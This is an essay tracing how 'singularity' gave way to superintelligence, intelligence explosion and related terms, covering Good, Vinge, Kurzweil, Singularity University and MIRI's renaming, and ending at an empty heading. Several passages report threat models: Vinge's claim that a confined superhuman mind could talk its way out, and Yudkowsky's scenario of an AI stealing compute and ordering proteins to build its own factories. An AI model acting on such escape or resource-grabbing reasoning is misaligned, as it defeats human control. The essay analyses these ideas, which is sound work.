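# From "singularity" to superintelligence, AGI and transformative AI: how the terms changed and what each one assumes

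## What "singularity" claimed before other terms replaced it

The technological singularity, or "the singularity", is a hypothetical time at which machine intelligence or accelerating technology changes the world radically. Mathematicians use the word for a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at x = 0, and physicists use it for the centre of a black hole. Writers on the future borrowed it for a point in history after which the usual forecasting methods fail. Until about 2012, people who worried about machines surpassing humans also commonly used it as the name for their whole subject. Most of them have since switched to other terms: superintelligence (an intellect far above the human level in virtually every domain), artificial general intelligence or AGI (AI with broad abilities at about human level) and transformative AI (AI that changes the world at least as much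 as the agricultural or industrial revolution did).

What "singularity" claimed is hard to pin down, so it is also hard to tell whether anything besides the vocabulary changed. AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, describes the usage as inconsistent: some versions stressed the speed of technological progress, others machines improving themselves, and others how little anyone can know about a strongly superhuman mind. Much of this thinking comes from I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge.

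### Good's argument

Irving John Good was a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began with the flat assertion that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine. The argument that made the paper famous takes up a single paragraph. Spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

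1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that humans need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

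The first three steps are true almost by definition. Humans build the first machine, it is better than they are at building machines, and so it can improve on what they built, including itself. One small gap is that Good compares the machine with any single person, while teams and companies design machines. A machine might be better than every engineer in a firm but not better than all of them working together, though Good's phrase "far surpass" may cover that case.

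The argument depends most on step 4, which Good supported with little more than the word "unquestionably". A second machine's improvement on the first doesn't show whether the third will improve on the second by as much, or how long each round will take. Good spent more effort on two other objections. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that building a machine with a man's intelligence would be pointless, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that whoever could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. The other objection came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job. Good answered that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

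Good's earlier versions differ from his 1965 one, in which the explosion is in intelligence. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) described people handing over "all the problems of science and technology" once machines began designing better machines. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) started from a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought one could probably build the equivalent of a baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. People would then educate the baby Newton, teach it how it was built and ask it for a larger and far more economical design. The explosion that follows is in science, and Good explains in a note that "explosive" means far faster than has ever occurred before in any science.

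Good's word "explosion" covers two separate claims, that machines will design better machines in a loop and that scientific progress will speed up. Machines could become more intelligent very quickly while slow experiments held science back. The editor of the 1962 volume similarly commented that some problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make appreciable progress on them.

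Good left open what would become of people. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes a timeline of early ideas, which records that Turing had already told an audience in 1951 to expect the machines to take control at some stage. In 1959 Good named Utopia and the extermination of the human race as the two possibilities, and thought it important to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1965 he cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth 100,000 million pounds or more to the world. He suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million Keyneses, or 10^17 pounds, "although the sign is uncertain". The proviso about docility in step 5 relies on the machine itself to explain how to control it, so it works as a safeguard only if the machine is already cooperative.

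He also gave dates. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century.

### Vinge's singularity

The word "singularity" came from *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of the mathematician by a close colleague. Ulam recalls a conversation about the ever-accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. The passage doesn't mention superhuman machines.

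Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction novelist, predicted in a 1983 piece for *Omni* magazine that we would soon create intelligences greater than our own. He compared the transition to the space-time at the centre of a black hole (the piece is quoted at length in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*). He stated the idea in full ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, where he called the creation of greater-than-human intelligence a point at which we must discard our models.

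Vinge had two lines of thought behind this, and only the second bears on prediction. The first is that machines would speed up change. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, humans solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" simulations in their heads, and machines would run those simulations faster still. This is a reason to expect rapid change but not unforeseeable change, since many fast processes are easy to forecast. The second distinguishes "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different quality. A dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand subjective years would probably never reach a human insight. If strongly superhuman minds are to us as we are to dogs, our guesses about them are poor however much effort we put in.

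Even so, Vinge made many guesses. He expected automation to take over higher and higher-level jobs before the singularity, and he considered physical extinction as one possible outcome after it. He seems to have held that forecasts become unreliable, which is a weaker claim than that nothing can be said.

He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
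- large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users;
- interfaces between humans and computers so intimate that the users count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

Of Vinge's routes to superhuman intelligence, only the first, pure AI, leaves humans out. He called the work on networks and interfaces Intelligence Amplification and thought it was very likely a much easier route than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans. His examples ranged from teams of humans and computers in chess tournaments (Good had already recommended close man-machine play in 1965) to direct links into the brain. He had hoped this route would also be clearly safer, but admitted he could not show that it was. Enhancing individuals might create "a rather sinister elite", and a creature built from scratch might be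 more benign than one with our evolutionary history of deadly competition. Still, the best future he could ask for was one in which humans became their own successors.

Vinge gave specific dates because a friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the previous thirty years promising results in thirty years. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended. Vinge had attached both a date and a merger with machines to the singularity before Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose 2005 book gave the word its popular meaning, did so.

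Vinge had one real disagreement with Good. He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also thought it was hopeless to try to confine such a machine, since a person locked in a house could talk their way out if their captors thought a million times more slowly. Rules strict enough to make the machine safe would also make it less able, he argued, and competition would favour versions without them.

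Vinge also described what would happen if the singularity never arrived. Hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s, and nothing would ever wake up. People would probably see the period as a golden age, but progress would have ended. He called superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity" and thought that without it we would get only a glut of technical riches. Many people now associate the word with material plenty, but Vinge thought plenty could come without a singularity.

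### From three senses to five claims

By 2007 the meanings had spread far enough apart to annoy people who worked on the subject. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), which then still had "Singularity" in its name, sorted the discussion into three schools:

- Accelerating change, which he associated with Kurzweil: technological change feeds on itself and follows smooth curves, so one can predict with fair precision when new technologies will arrive.
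- The event horizon, associated with Vinge: technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and nobody can predict what minds smarter than ours will do.
- The intelligence explosion, associated with Good and with Yudkowsky himself: minds smarter than ours will use their intelligence to make smarter minds again, in a loop that ends in superintelligence.

Yudkowsky gave each school a modest "core" claim and a strong one, and observed that the core claims support each other while the strong ones tend to conflict. Two people could therefore agree that the singularity was coming and expect incompatible things. For example, someone might describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Such a description is impossible on the strong event-horizon view, and the curve is wrong on the strong explosion view,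 because progress would by then run at the speed of transistors rather than neurons.

For comparing the words that came later, a list of separate claims is more useful than a list of schools. Each school contributes one: acceleration, unpredictability and feedback. The second and third schools also presuppose that something will surpass human intelligence, which accelerating change does not need and which is absent from the conversation Ulam reported. What becomes of humanity is missing from Yudkowsky's scheme, but Good and Vinge both cared about it a great deal. That makes five:

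1. Threshold: machines surpass humans. (Vinge would also count enhanced or networked humans.)
2. Feedback: they speed up their own improvement.
3. Acceleration: technology or economic growth speeds up.
4. Unpredictability: we cannot foresee what follows.
5. Outcome: what becomes of humanity, whether extinction, redundancy, merger or something better.

Feedback and acceleration are the two ideas that writers most often confuse. Yudkowsky's strong claim is that each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If that average is *k*, one initial improvement yields 1 + *k* + *k*² + … improvements in total. The sum is 2 if *k* is 0.5 and 10 if *k* is 0.9. If *k* is 1 or more, the sum grows until it reaches physical limits. All of these cases involve feedback, but it dies out when *k* is below 1. The value of *k* also doesn't determine the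 pace, since progress would still be slow if *k* were above 1 but each round took ten years. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, makes a related distinction between loops by their delays, which are shortest for improving software and longest for expanding chip production, because that requires new factories.

None of the five claims depends on a date or a particular route, since all of them could hold in 2030 or 2300, and through silicon or biology. If a later term includes a date or a route, it adds to the original claims.

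### The test, tried on "ultraintelligent machine"

For each later term, we need to find out which claims it keeps, which it drops, and what it adds without argument. A term keeps a claim if the claim is part of its definition or follows from the definition by steps that somebody has given. It drops a claim if a person can use the term correctly and deny the claim. Dropping a claim does not refute it. Someone who says "AGI" may believe in an intelligence explosion as firmly as Good did, but using the term no longer commits them to that belief. A term adds something without argument if its wording implies an assumption that its users do not defend.

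Good's term, "ultraintelligent machine", predates Vinge's "singularity" and so did not replace it, but it is a convenient test case. Its definition includes the threshold claim in a very demanding form. It also includes part of the feedback claim, since machine design is an intellectual activity and the machine can therefore improve on itself, though the definition leaves *k* open. The term does not include the other three claims, even though Good asserted versions of them in the same paper, where he expected society to change in an "unimaginable" way. An ultraintelligent machine could be so expensive to run that it hardly affected the wider economy; Good put the cost of simulating a whole brain at a hundred billion dollars. Its behaviour might also be quite predictable, and it could be docile or not.

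Good's definition also adds two restrictions. The word "machine" excludes most of Vinge's routes, although Good had written in 1962 that if machine intelligence had a ceiling, the main hope of an explosive development would lie in specially bred men and women. The word "all" matters more, because Good required the machine to surpass humans at all intellectual activities, while his second step uses only one, designing machines. A machine that outdid every human at design but was bad at poetry and politics would start the same loop. The explosion could therefore begin before anyone had built the ultraintelligent machine that was supposed to cause it.

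## Kurzweil and Singularity University: a date, a merger and abundance

Ray Kurzweil began forecasting technology for a commercial reason. He built a reading machine for blind people in the 1970s, and he noticed that most inventions fail because they come at the wrong time, even when they work. So he started to model how fast computers, memory and communications improved. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) extended the trends back to the origin of life and forward past the middle of this century. Popular accounts of the bestseller simplify its argument to a singularity in 2045, when people merge with machines.

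### A period, not an instant

Kurzweil defines the singularity as "a future period during which the pace of technological change will be so rapid" that it transforms human life irreversibly. He bases this on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He argues that biological and then technological evolution uses the products of each stage to create the next, so each stage takes less time. He says the pace of basic technical innovation now doubles every decade, and the power of information technology doubles about every year.

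Even at the slower rate, Kurzweil expects the 21st century to bring on the order of 20,000 years of progress, measured at the pace of the year 2000. Counting each decade at the pace it ends with gives roughly that figure: 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460.

Unlike 1/x, though, an exponential curve is finite at every date, so it has no singular point. Kurzweil accepts this, writing that growth rates will stay finite and that history will appear to break only for "unenhanced biological humanity". He also thinks we are reaching the "knee of the curve", where growth becomes explosive, but the position of the knee depends on how one draws the chart. Whatever the height of the vertical axis, an exponential looks almost flat until a few doublings below the top, where it seems to take off. The year of the singularity therefore can't be read from the shape of the curve, and Kurzweil needed another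 way to pick one.

### The arithmetic behind 2045

He did it by comparing computers with brains. Kurzweil measures both in calculations per second (cps), and the sum goes like this:

1. A machine needs about 10^16 cps to do what one human brain does. Ten billion brains make 10^26 cps.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10^17 cps.
3. The world will by then spend about $10^12 a year on computation, which is a billion purchases of $1,000. So each year's new machines will add 10^9 × 10^17 = 10^26 cps, about as much as all human brains together.
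4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26 cps. At the same spending, a year's new machines will add 10^35 cps, a billion times as much as all human brains.

Kurzweil expects machine intelligence to match humanity's total in the early 2030s, but he doesn't call that the singularity because it is not yet "a profound expansion of our intelligence". He sets the date at 2045, when he expects machine intelligence to be a billion times humanity's total.

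The date depends mainly on the growth between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s. Going from 10^17 to 10^26 cps takes about thirty doublings. At one doubling a year, the rate Kurzweil usually quotes, that would take until the early 2060s. For it to happen in thirteen years, computing power per dollar would have to double about every five months.

Kurzweil answers that the growth rate itself rises. As computers become more cost-effective, companies invest more in improving them, and they improve faster. In Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*, he says this produces a billionfold gain within 25 years, where yearly doubling would take 30. Thirteen years is a much stronger claim. His calculation also holds spending at $10^12 a year from 2030 to the mid-2040s, although he attributes the speed-up to growing investment. He may have kept spending flat out of caution, but then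 the faster growth needs another cause, such as machines that design better machines.

He also gives a more generous figure of 10^20 cps for $1,000 in the early 2030s, assuming specialised chips and computing power borrowed over the internet. From there, a doubling every eight months is enough. But on that figure, one year's new machines would already have a thousand times the capacity of all human brains, and it is harder to see why this wouldn't count as a profound expansion too.

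The choice of a billion is the other weak point. AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, reconstructs the calculation and finds it unclear why the events of the mid-2040s would be disruptive but those of the early 2030s would not. It suggests that the number makes some sense as an upper bound, a point by which something disruptive should already have happened. Requiring a million instead of a billion brings the date forward by only about four years at Kurzweil's five-month doublings, compared with ten years at yearly doublings.

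AI Impacts also notes that Kurzweil compares a year's production of computers with the total stock of brains. This makes little difference here, because if production grows as fast as he thinks, all the older machines together add only about a quarter to the latest year's output.

Software matters much more. Kurzweil agrees that hardware is necessary but not sufficient. He expected the software to come from studying the brain. He said that the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year and that working models followed soon after the data, and he predicted effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. AI Impacts points out that he never compared the pace of this understanding with that of hardware, or measured it in years. Better pictures of the brain don't guarantee a proportionate gain in understanding. Vinge had been more careful in 1993. He expected the software to involve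 "lots of false starts", so that machine minds would arrive only after hardware had gone well beyond the brain. Software could also advance faster than expected, in ways that a curve of computing power per dollar would not predict. Transpolitica gives the example of neural networks, which were a fringe activity in AI until breakthroughs around 2012 put them at its centre.

### The merger

None of the steps above links a computer to a brain. Kurzweil introduces the merger by counting the machines' capacity as an expansion of *our* intelligence, and he needs a separate argument for that.

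Kurzweil imagines billions of nanobots, robots measured in millionths of a metre, in the capillaries of the brain. They would exchange signals with neurons, first to produce virtual reality from inside the nervous system and later to extend thought. The biological part of a person's intelligence has a fixed capacity, while the machine part would at least double every year. In his parable, a pond owner leaves on holiday when lily pads cover less than 1 percent of the water and returns seven doublings later to find the pond full. Doubling yearly, a machine part that starts at 1 percent of a person's capacity would likewise overtake the biological part in seven years, and ten years after that it would be more than a thousand times as large.

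This shows that most of the computation would happen outside the neurons, but not that the person would be doing it. Kurzweil complains that neurons are millions of times slower than circuits, so in a mind that is 99.9 percent machine, the biological part would presumably lag far behind the rest. A critic could describe the same process as gradual replacement.

His reply depends partly on how he defines "human". "Future machines will be human, even if they are not biological", he writes, because they will come out of human civilisation and continue it. On that definition, a world in which machines had replaced every living person could still count as human. Kurzweil thinks biological people will survive, though, and that superhuman intelligences will appear to them as "devoted servants", because he expects these minds to respect their biological heritage. This is much more hopeful than Vinge's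 comparison with humans and rabbits. When Kurzweil quotes Good on the last invention, he leaves out the proviso about docility. He discusses protection from "unfriendly" AI only much later, in a chapter on dangers.

Kurzweil was not consistent about how the merger relates to the singularity. In the book, the singularity is the "culmination" of the merger. In *A singularity q + a* (Kurzweil, 2005), from the same year, he calls the merger "just the precursor." In this account, the singularity comes when machines redesign themselves so quickly that unenhanced people can't follow, which is close to Good's intelligence explosion.

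The version of the singularity that survived is the merger of people with AI. Kurzweil's sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), is subtitled *When We Merge with AI*. According to the summary by its publisher, Penguin, AI will exceed human intelligence by the end of the 2020s and vastly outstrip it during the 2030s, and by 2045 people will be able to connect their brains directly to AI, which will make them a million times more intelligent. The summary ends with "This is the Singularity" and doesn't mention self-improvement.

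The dates are the ones he gave in 2005, when he expected computers to pass for human in conversation (the Turing test) by the end of the 2020s. According to PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045*, he now gives 2029 for both human-level intelligence and AGI. The multiple has changed from a billion, which compared a year's new computers with all human brains, to a million, which describes how much a connected person gains. Kurzweil has mixed the two measures himself. Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* quotes him as saying that humans will multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines.

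Journalists have shortened the idea further. PC Gamer explains the singularity as "the melding of human consciousness and AI", and the NZ Herald calls it a long-hypothesised moment when people will merge with AI. In the Herald's interview, Kurzweil supports the forecast with a chart of how much computing power a dollar has bought over 85 years. The chart is evidence that computing gets cheaper, but it doesn't help predict whether anyone will connect a computer to a brain.

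### Abundance and Singularity University

Kurzweil introduced material plenty to answer the objection that the world would become overcrowded if people stopped dying. In the 2005 questions and answers, he replied that table-top machines would rearrange molecules to make almost anything from cheap raw materials, while solar panels would need to capture only 0.03 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The result would be "radical wealth creation", enough for any conceivable population. He expected the table-top machines in the 2020s, some twenty years before the singularity. His timetable therefore puts plenty before the singularity, and people could have it without one, as Vinge had also thought.

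Kurzweil called the coming period "neither utopian nor dystopian" and warned that a terrorist could use the same biotechnology that cures cancer to build a deadly virus. He told the US Congress it should fund a crash programme to defend against new viruses.

Peter Diamandis, the entrepreneur behind the XPRIZE competitions, made abundance a theme in its own right. He and Kurzweil founded Singularity University in 2008 and announced it at a TED talk the following year. It began as a nonprofit, sponsored by companies such as Nokia, with a ten-week summer programme for people who wanted to use technology against global problems. In 2012 Diamandis and the journalist Steven Kotler published *Abundance*, arguing that fast-improving technologies could soon meet everyone's basic needs. The university has since become a company, also known as Singularity Group, that sells courses to executives, supports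 start-ups and does consulting.

Singularity University's courses have had themes such as "Harness the power of exponential technology". Transpolitica describes a "singularity", in the university's usage, as roughly what happened when digital photography displaced film: a technology improves slowly, disappoints its enthusiasts, then suddenly overtakes its rival. This can happen many times in a decade across industries, and it doesn't require machines to be intelligent.

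Even sympathetic observers found this confusing. In *The Singularity Wars*, Joshua Fox (2013) complained that the university's work had little to do with the singularity even as Kurzweil defined it. Kurzweil wrote about the 2040s and a human condition altered beyond recognition, while the university mostly dealt with "whizzy next-gen technology", which Yudkowsky called "technoyay". Fox had also heard graduates say that they had been "at Singularity last week", using the word as short for the university's name.

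Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied in the comments that the university would surely contest this, because Kurzweil's singularity is about technological change that accelerates until it transforms the world, and the university helps people contribute to that acceleration, or at least ride it. Fox agreed "to some extent" but said that Kurzweil cared about a point at which change is blindingly fast, while the university taught the relatively slow stage before it.

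Kurzweil's text supports Fox's case better than Muehlhauser's. Kurzweil would not apply the word "singularity" even to years in which new computers matched every brain on Earth, so he could hardly apply it to a business course about the technology of 2013. Muehlhauser's reply shows only that the course might prepare people for a singularity. Fox eventually gave up the point, but for another reason. The university had just bought the "Singularity" brand, so the word could now mean accelerating technology in general, and he saw no sense in arguing about words.

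### Drift or emphasis?

Much of Kurzweil's version has a precedent in Vinge's essay, including the merger, the acceleration and the dates, which Vinge also based largely on the trend in hardware. Kurzweil quotes a long passage from Vinge just before explaining the history of the word. There would be little to object to if Kurzweil had only stressed some parts of the essay more than others.

He also reversed the order of cause and effect. Vinge argued that the creation of superhuman minds causes the upheaval. He thought von Neumann's remark about accelerating progress concerned only "normal progress", which was not enough. Kurzweil holds that progress has been accelerating since life began, and that superhuman minds allow the acceleration to continue. He brings in machines that improve themselves to answer the objection that progress must level off once humans can't keep up. Feedback therefore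 sustains the existing trend in Kurzweil's account, while Good and Vinge expect it to cause a break with earlier trends.

Vinge and Kurzweil therefore forecast different speeds. Vinge expected the runaway to be faster than any earlier technical revolution and possibly to surprise even the researchers who set it off. He wondered what the world would look like a month or two afterwards, "or a day or two". At that speed, people might not have time to adapt. Kurzweil expects human-level machines in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, which would give people about sixteen years to adapt.

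So Kurzweil rearranged the idea but kept most of its parts, and the larger losses came later, as the word passed to the press and the university. Measured against the five claims, the three uses compare as follows:

| Claim | Kurzweil in 2005 | The popular "merger in 2045" | Singularity University's usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Kept: machines surpass unenhanced humans | Kept only for humans joined to machines | Dropped |
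| Feedback | Kept, as the way the trend continues | Dropped | Dropped |
| Acceleration | Kept, as the central claim | Used as evidence, not part of the meaning | Kept, for single technologies |
| Unpredictability | Weakened | Dropped | Weakened: disruptions are hard to see coming |
| Outcome | Human life transformed; destruction remains possible | Merger | Left open, with plenty as the hope |

Kurzweil weakens the claim of unpredictability in two ways. First, he finds it "difficult, although not impossible" to look past the event horizon. This is close to Vinge's practice, since Vinge made many guesses himself. Second, Kurzweil claims that progress towards the horizon is predictable. In the 2005 questions and answers, he argues that technology as a whole is predictable even though single projects are not, just as a gas follows precise laws even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule.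 The analogy works only if the successes and failures of projects are largely independent, so that they average out, but a war or a long depression would affect thousands of projects at once. Transpolitica similarly lists a stable and supportive society among the conditions for technological progress that can vary unpredictably.

The popular meaning also adds a year and the requirement that people merge with machines. The requirement causes more trouble than the year because it fixes the outcome in advance. Under this definition, a machine intelligence that surpassed humans and killed them all would not be a singularity, though Good and Vinge had both thought such an ending possible.

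## The Singularity Institute drops the word, 2012 to 2013

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and his partners founded it in 2000, five years before Kurzweil's bestseller and eight years before Singularity University. It focused on AI that improves itself, so it used "singularity" to mean roughly Good's intelligence explosion. It sold the "Singularity" brand to the university in December 2012 and took its present name in January 2013.

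### From the Summits to the sale

The institute had done much to tie itself to Kurzweil. In 2006 the two launched the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that regularly drew more than 800 people, according to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*. Its speakers included the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, but also Peter Diamandis and Intel's chief technology officer. *The Singularity Wars* describes the event as always off-topic for the institute, because people spoke about whatever advanced technology interested them. Kurzweil was also on the institute's board for some years until 2010. Muehlhauser later concluded from the minutes that, because of a misunderstanding, Kurzweil hadn't known he was a member for most of that time.

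By early September 2012 Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, was asking supporters for a new name. His post, *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"*, starts with a potential supporter who sent the institute's mission summary to an AI researcher and asked whether these people were serious. The researcher saw the word "singularity" and sent back a critique of Kurzweil's technology curves, apparently without reading the summary, which didn't mention accelerating change. A friend in Britain avoided the word when talking about AI risk because people he knew thought the accelerating-change version "a bit mental".

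Muehlhauser wrote that "singularity" had meant an intelligence explosion, the arrival of superintelligence or an event horizon until Kurzweil's book changed how most people understood it. This history is oversimplified, because the word already referred to accelerating progress when Ulam recorded it. But Muehlhauser's complaint was about how people understood the word in 2012, so it holds regardless of who used the word first.

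He suggested four names: the Center for AI Safety, the I.J. Good Institute, Beneficial Architectures Research and A.I. Impacts Research. Some people who replied had similar stories. One knew a prestigious academic who had dismissed the institute because of its name. Another pointed out that explaining the different kinds of singularity could make things worse, since an outsider might hear only "internal doctrinal squabbling". Others defended the name because it attracted clever people who were comfortable with strange ideas, or doubted that a few anecdotes justified an expensive change. Muehlhauser wrote that the institute would "almost certainly" keep its name for the next year.

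The institute kept the name for about five more months. On 6 December, Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the Summit, along with the "Singularity Institute" brand and web domain. The university planned a bigger conference with tracks on energy, medicine and design as well as AI. Neither side's announcement gave a price. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) said that the institute had agreed to change its name "to reduce brand confusion". Most of the money from the sale would go into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team", researchers who would work out how to build a self-improving AI with aims that are good for people. For twelve years the institute had mainly built a movement, and it now wanted to spend much more of its money on research. It had already handed its training in rational thinking to a new organisation, the Center for Applied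 Rationality.

MIRI announced its new name on 30 January 2013 and gave several reasons:

- The agreement with the university required a change, so that people would stop confusing the two organisations.
- In its market research, researchers said they could feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded too narrow or "partisan".
- An organisation's work can change over time, so its name should be very general, as the names of university departments usually are.
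- The new name suited a shift towards technical research.

The mission did not change. It was still "to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society".

### How far the change was commercial

The official notice of 30 January doesn't mention that the meaning of "singularity" had changed, but Muehlhauser had said in the university's press release that it "has broadened" since 2000. Yudkowsky wrote more bluntly on his own website that the term had once been much narrower and had since picked up "all sorts of unsavory connotations", so readers should forget it. Supporters who welcomed the new name said much the same. One thought that "singularity" had pretty much lost its meaning and gave newcomers all kinds of odd first impressions.

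Joshua Fox, who wrote *The Singularity Wars*, saw a further advantage in dropping "artificial intelligence" at the same time. The phrase had had a bad reputation in the software industry since the early 1990s, when confidence and interest in AI collapsed in one of the field's "winters". Fox had worked for a software start-up that avoided the phrase even internally, although its founder had a doctorate in computer science. "Machine intelligence" was too rare to have acquired the same reputation.

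The sale explains the timing of the change. Muehlhauser had expected to keep the name for at least another year, but the institute couldn't keep it once the university owned the brand. The best evidence for why the institute was willing to sell is Muehlhauser's earlier post, which he wrote before any sale was announced, when he had no deal to justify. He already thought the word was driving away the people he most wanted to reach. Fox compares the sale to a result associated with the economist Ronald Coase, that if two parties can bargain easily, property tends to end up with the one who values it more. The university still had a use for the name, which had become a nuisance to the institute.

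A new name could fix only one of two kinds of confusion. Some people mistook the institute for Singularity University. After the sale, a salesman who had been told that the university had bought the Summit still wrote to the institute about his product, "now that you have acquired the Singularity Summit". Any distinctive name would have helped with that. The AI researcher in Muehlhauser's story had instead attributed Kurzweil's thesis to the institute, and he might have done so even if Singularity University had never existed. To prevent this, the institute had to stop using "singularity" in its arguments as well as in its name. Neither announcement of the sale mentions any such obligation, but MIRI largely did so, which suggests that the word's meaning mattered to it apart from the deal.

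The new name implies none of the five claims. As Fox noted, it would suit any AI research group, including one that wanted to build intelligent machines as fast as possible. The threshold ("smarter-than-human") and the concern about the outcome ("benefits society") stayed in MIRI's mission statement. MIRI still needed another term for the subject itself.

### "Intelligence explosion" as a substitute

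The obvious candidate to replace "singularity" was Good's phrase "intelligence explosion", which people at the institute had long used alongside it. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) still used both terms for the same chain of events, in which human-level AI leads "fairly rapidly" to systems that far surpass humanity as a whole. A year later, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) distinguished the thesis of an intelligence explosion from that of a general speed-up of technology or the economy, "which is now often termed a 'Singularity.'"

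His example was a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which computers run emulations of scanned human brains. Owners can turn capital directly into skilled labour by running more copies, so the world economy ends up doubling every few months. Yet nobody in the model is smarter than the smartest living human, and nobody designs a better mind. Growth can therefore accelerate without an intelligence explosion, which is why the new term drops the claim of acceleration.

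The remaining question was how much more intelligent an AI becomes when it uses its intelligence to improve itself. Yudkowsky used *k* for the number of further improvements that each improvement triggers. He borrowed the letter from nuclear physics, where it is the number of further neutrons that each neutron leads to. In the first self-sustaining human-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly only because 0.6 percent of the neutrons were "delayed", arriving later from the breakdown of fission products. If *k* had been 1.0006 from "prompt" neutrons alone, which fission releases almost immediately, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

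Yudkowsky described three ways in which the corresponding process in AI might go:

- **Fizzle (*k* below 1).** Returns grow only with the logarithm of the effort. Suppose a million units of work buy 6 units of improvement, using logarithms to base 10. Adding those 6 units to the original million raises the yield to only about 6.0000026. Life goes on mostly as before.
- **Combustion (*k* slightly above 1).** Machines take over more and more mental work as they get cheaper, and growth gradually speeds up. No single system contributes more than a tiny part of the progress. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
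- **Explosion (prompt *k* far above 1).** One system rewrites its own software, or buys or steals a great deal of computing power, without waiting for new chip factories. It is then clever enough to design proteins, order them from laboratories by email and use them to build molecular factories of its own.

Yudkowsky's case for the explosion relied partly on evolution. Producing modern humans from earlier hominids did not take exponentially more natural selection at each stage, so large gains in intelligence may not require exponentially more effort. Humans have also never been able to use the gains from science to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons, as an AI could. He called his summary of the evolutionary record "incredibly oversimplified". The argument also assumes that steps that were easy for natural selection are easy for engineers, which he discussed separately. The evolutionary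 record can make the fizzle less likely, but we can't use it to determine how quickly a machine would improve.

Combustion includes the feedback claim, since AIs help to improve AI and *k* is above 1. But Yudkowsky did not call it an explosion, because it happens too slowly. His use of "explosion" therefore includes a claim about speed that isn't among the five. A person could deny that claim and still accept that machines will improve themselves until they surpass us. Yudkowsky argued for the speed at length, but someone who picks up the term without his argument simply assumes it.

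MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* keeps the threshold but drops Good's requirement that the first machine surpass people at everything. In the FAQ, the process starts when a machine surpasses human skill at designing AI and ends with a machine vastly more intelligent than any human. Yudkowsky allowed that self-improvement could also describe genetically engineered humans or people linked to computers, but he concentrated on machines, which he thought would be easier to improve deliberately than brains.

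Unpredictability is no longer part of the definition. Yudkowsky thought we probably can't know when an intelligence explosion would happen, which argues against naming a year such as 2045, but he hoped to learn whether one could happen at all. He also argued that a smarter mind need not be wholly unpredictable. The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, could predict that it would win even though they couldn't foresee its individual moves. If they could have foreseen them, they would have been at least as good at chess as it was. Similarly, a person who knew a superhuman machine's goals might be able to predict the result without being able to guess its methods. Vinge's comparison with dogs therefore supports a narrower conclusion than he drew.

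That proviso about the machine's goals concerns the outcome, which Yudkowsky deliberately kept out of the term. In his view, whether a machine's rise to great power would be good or bad depends strictly on its goals. To conclude that it would probably be dangerous, he needed three more theses: that a mind can be highly intelligent and pursue almost any goal, that human values are too complicated to compress into a simple instruction, and that most goals give a machine a reason to acquire energy and matter, including the matter that people are made of. A critic can reject any of these and still accept the idea of an intelligence explosion. This separation made the argument easier to examine than it had been under "singularity", but a newcomer can no longer tell from the phrase alone why anyone should worry.

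### A process or an event

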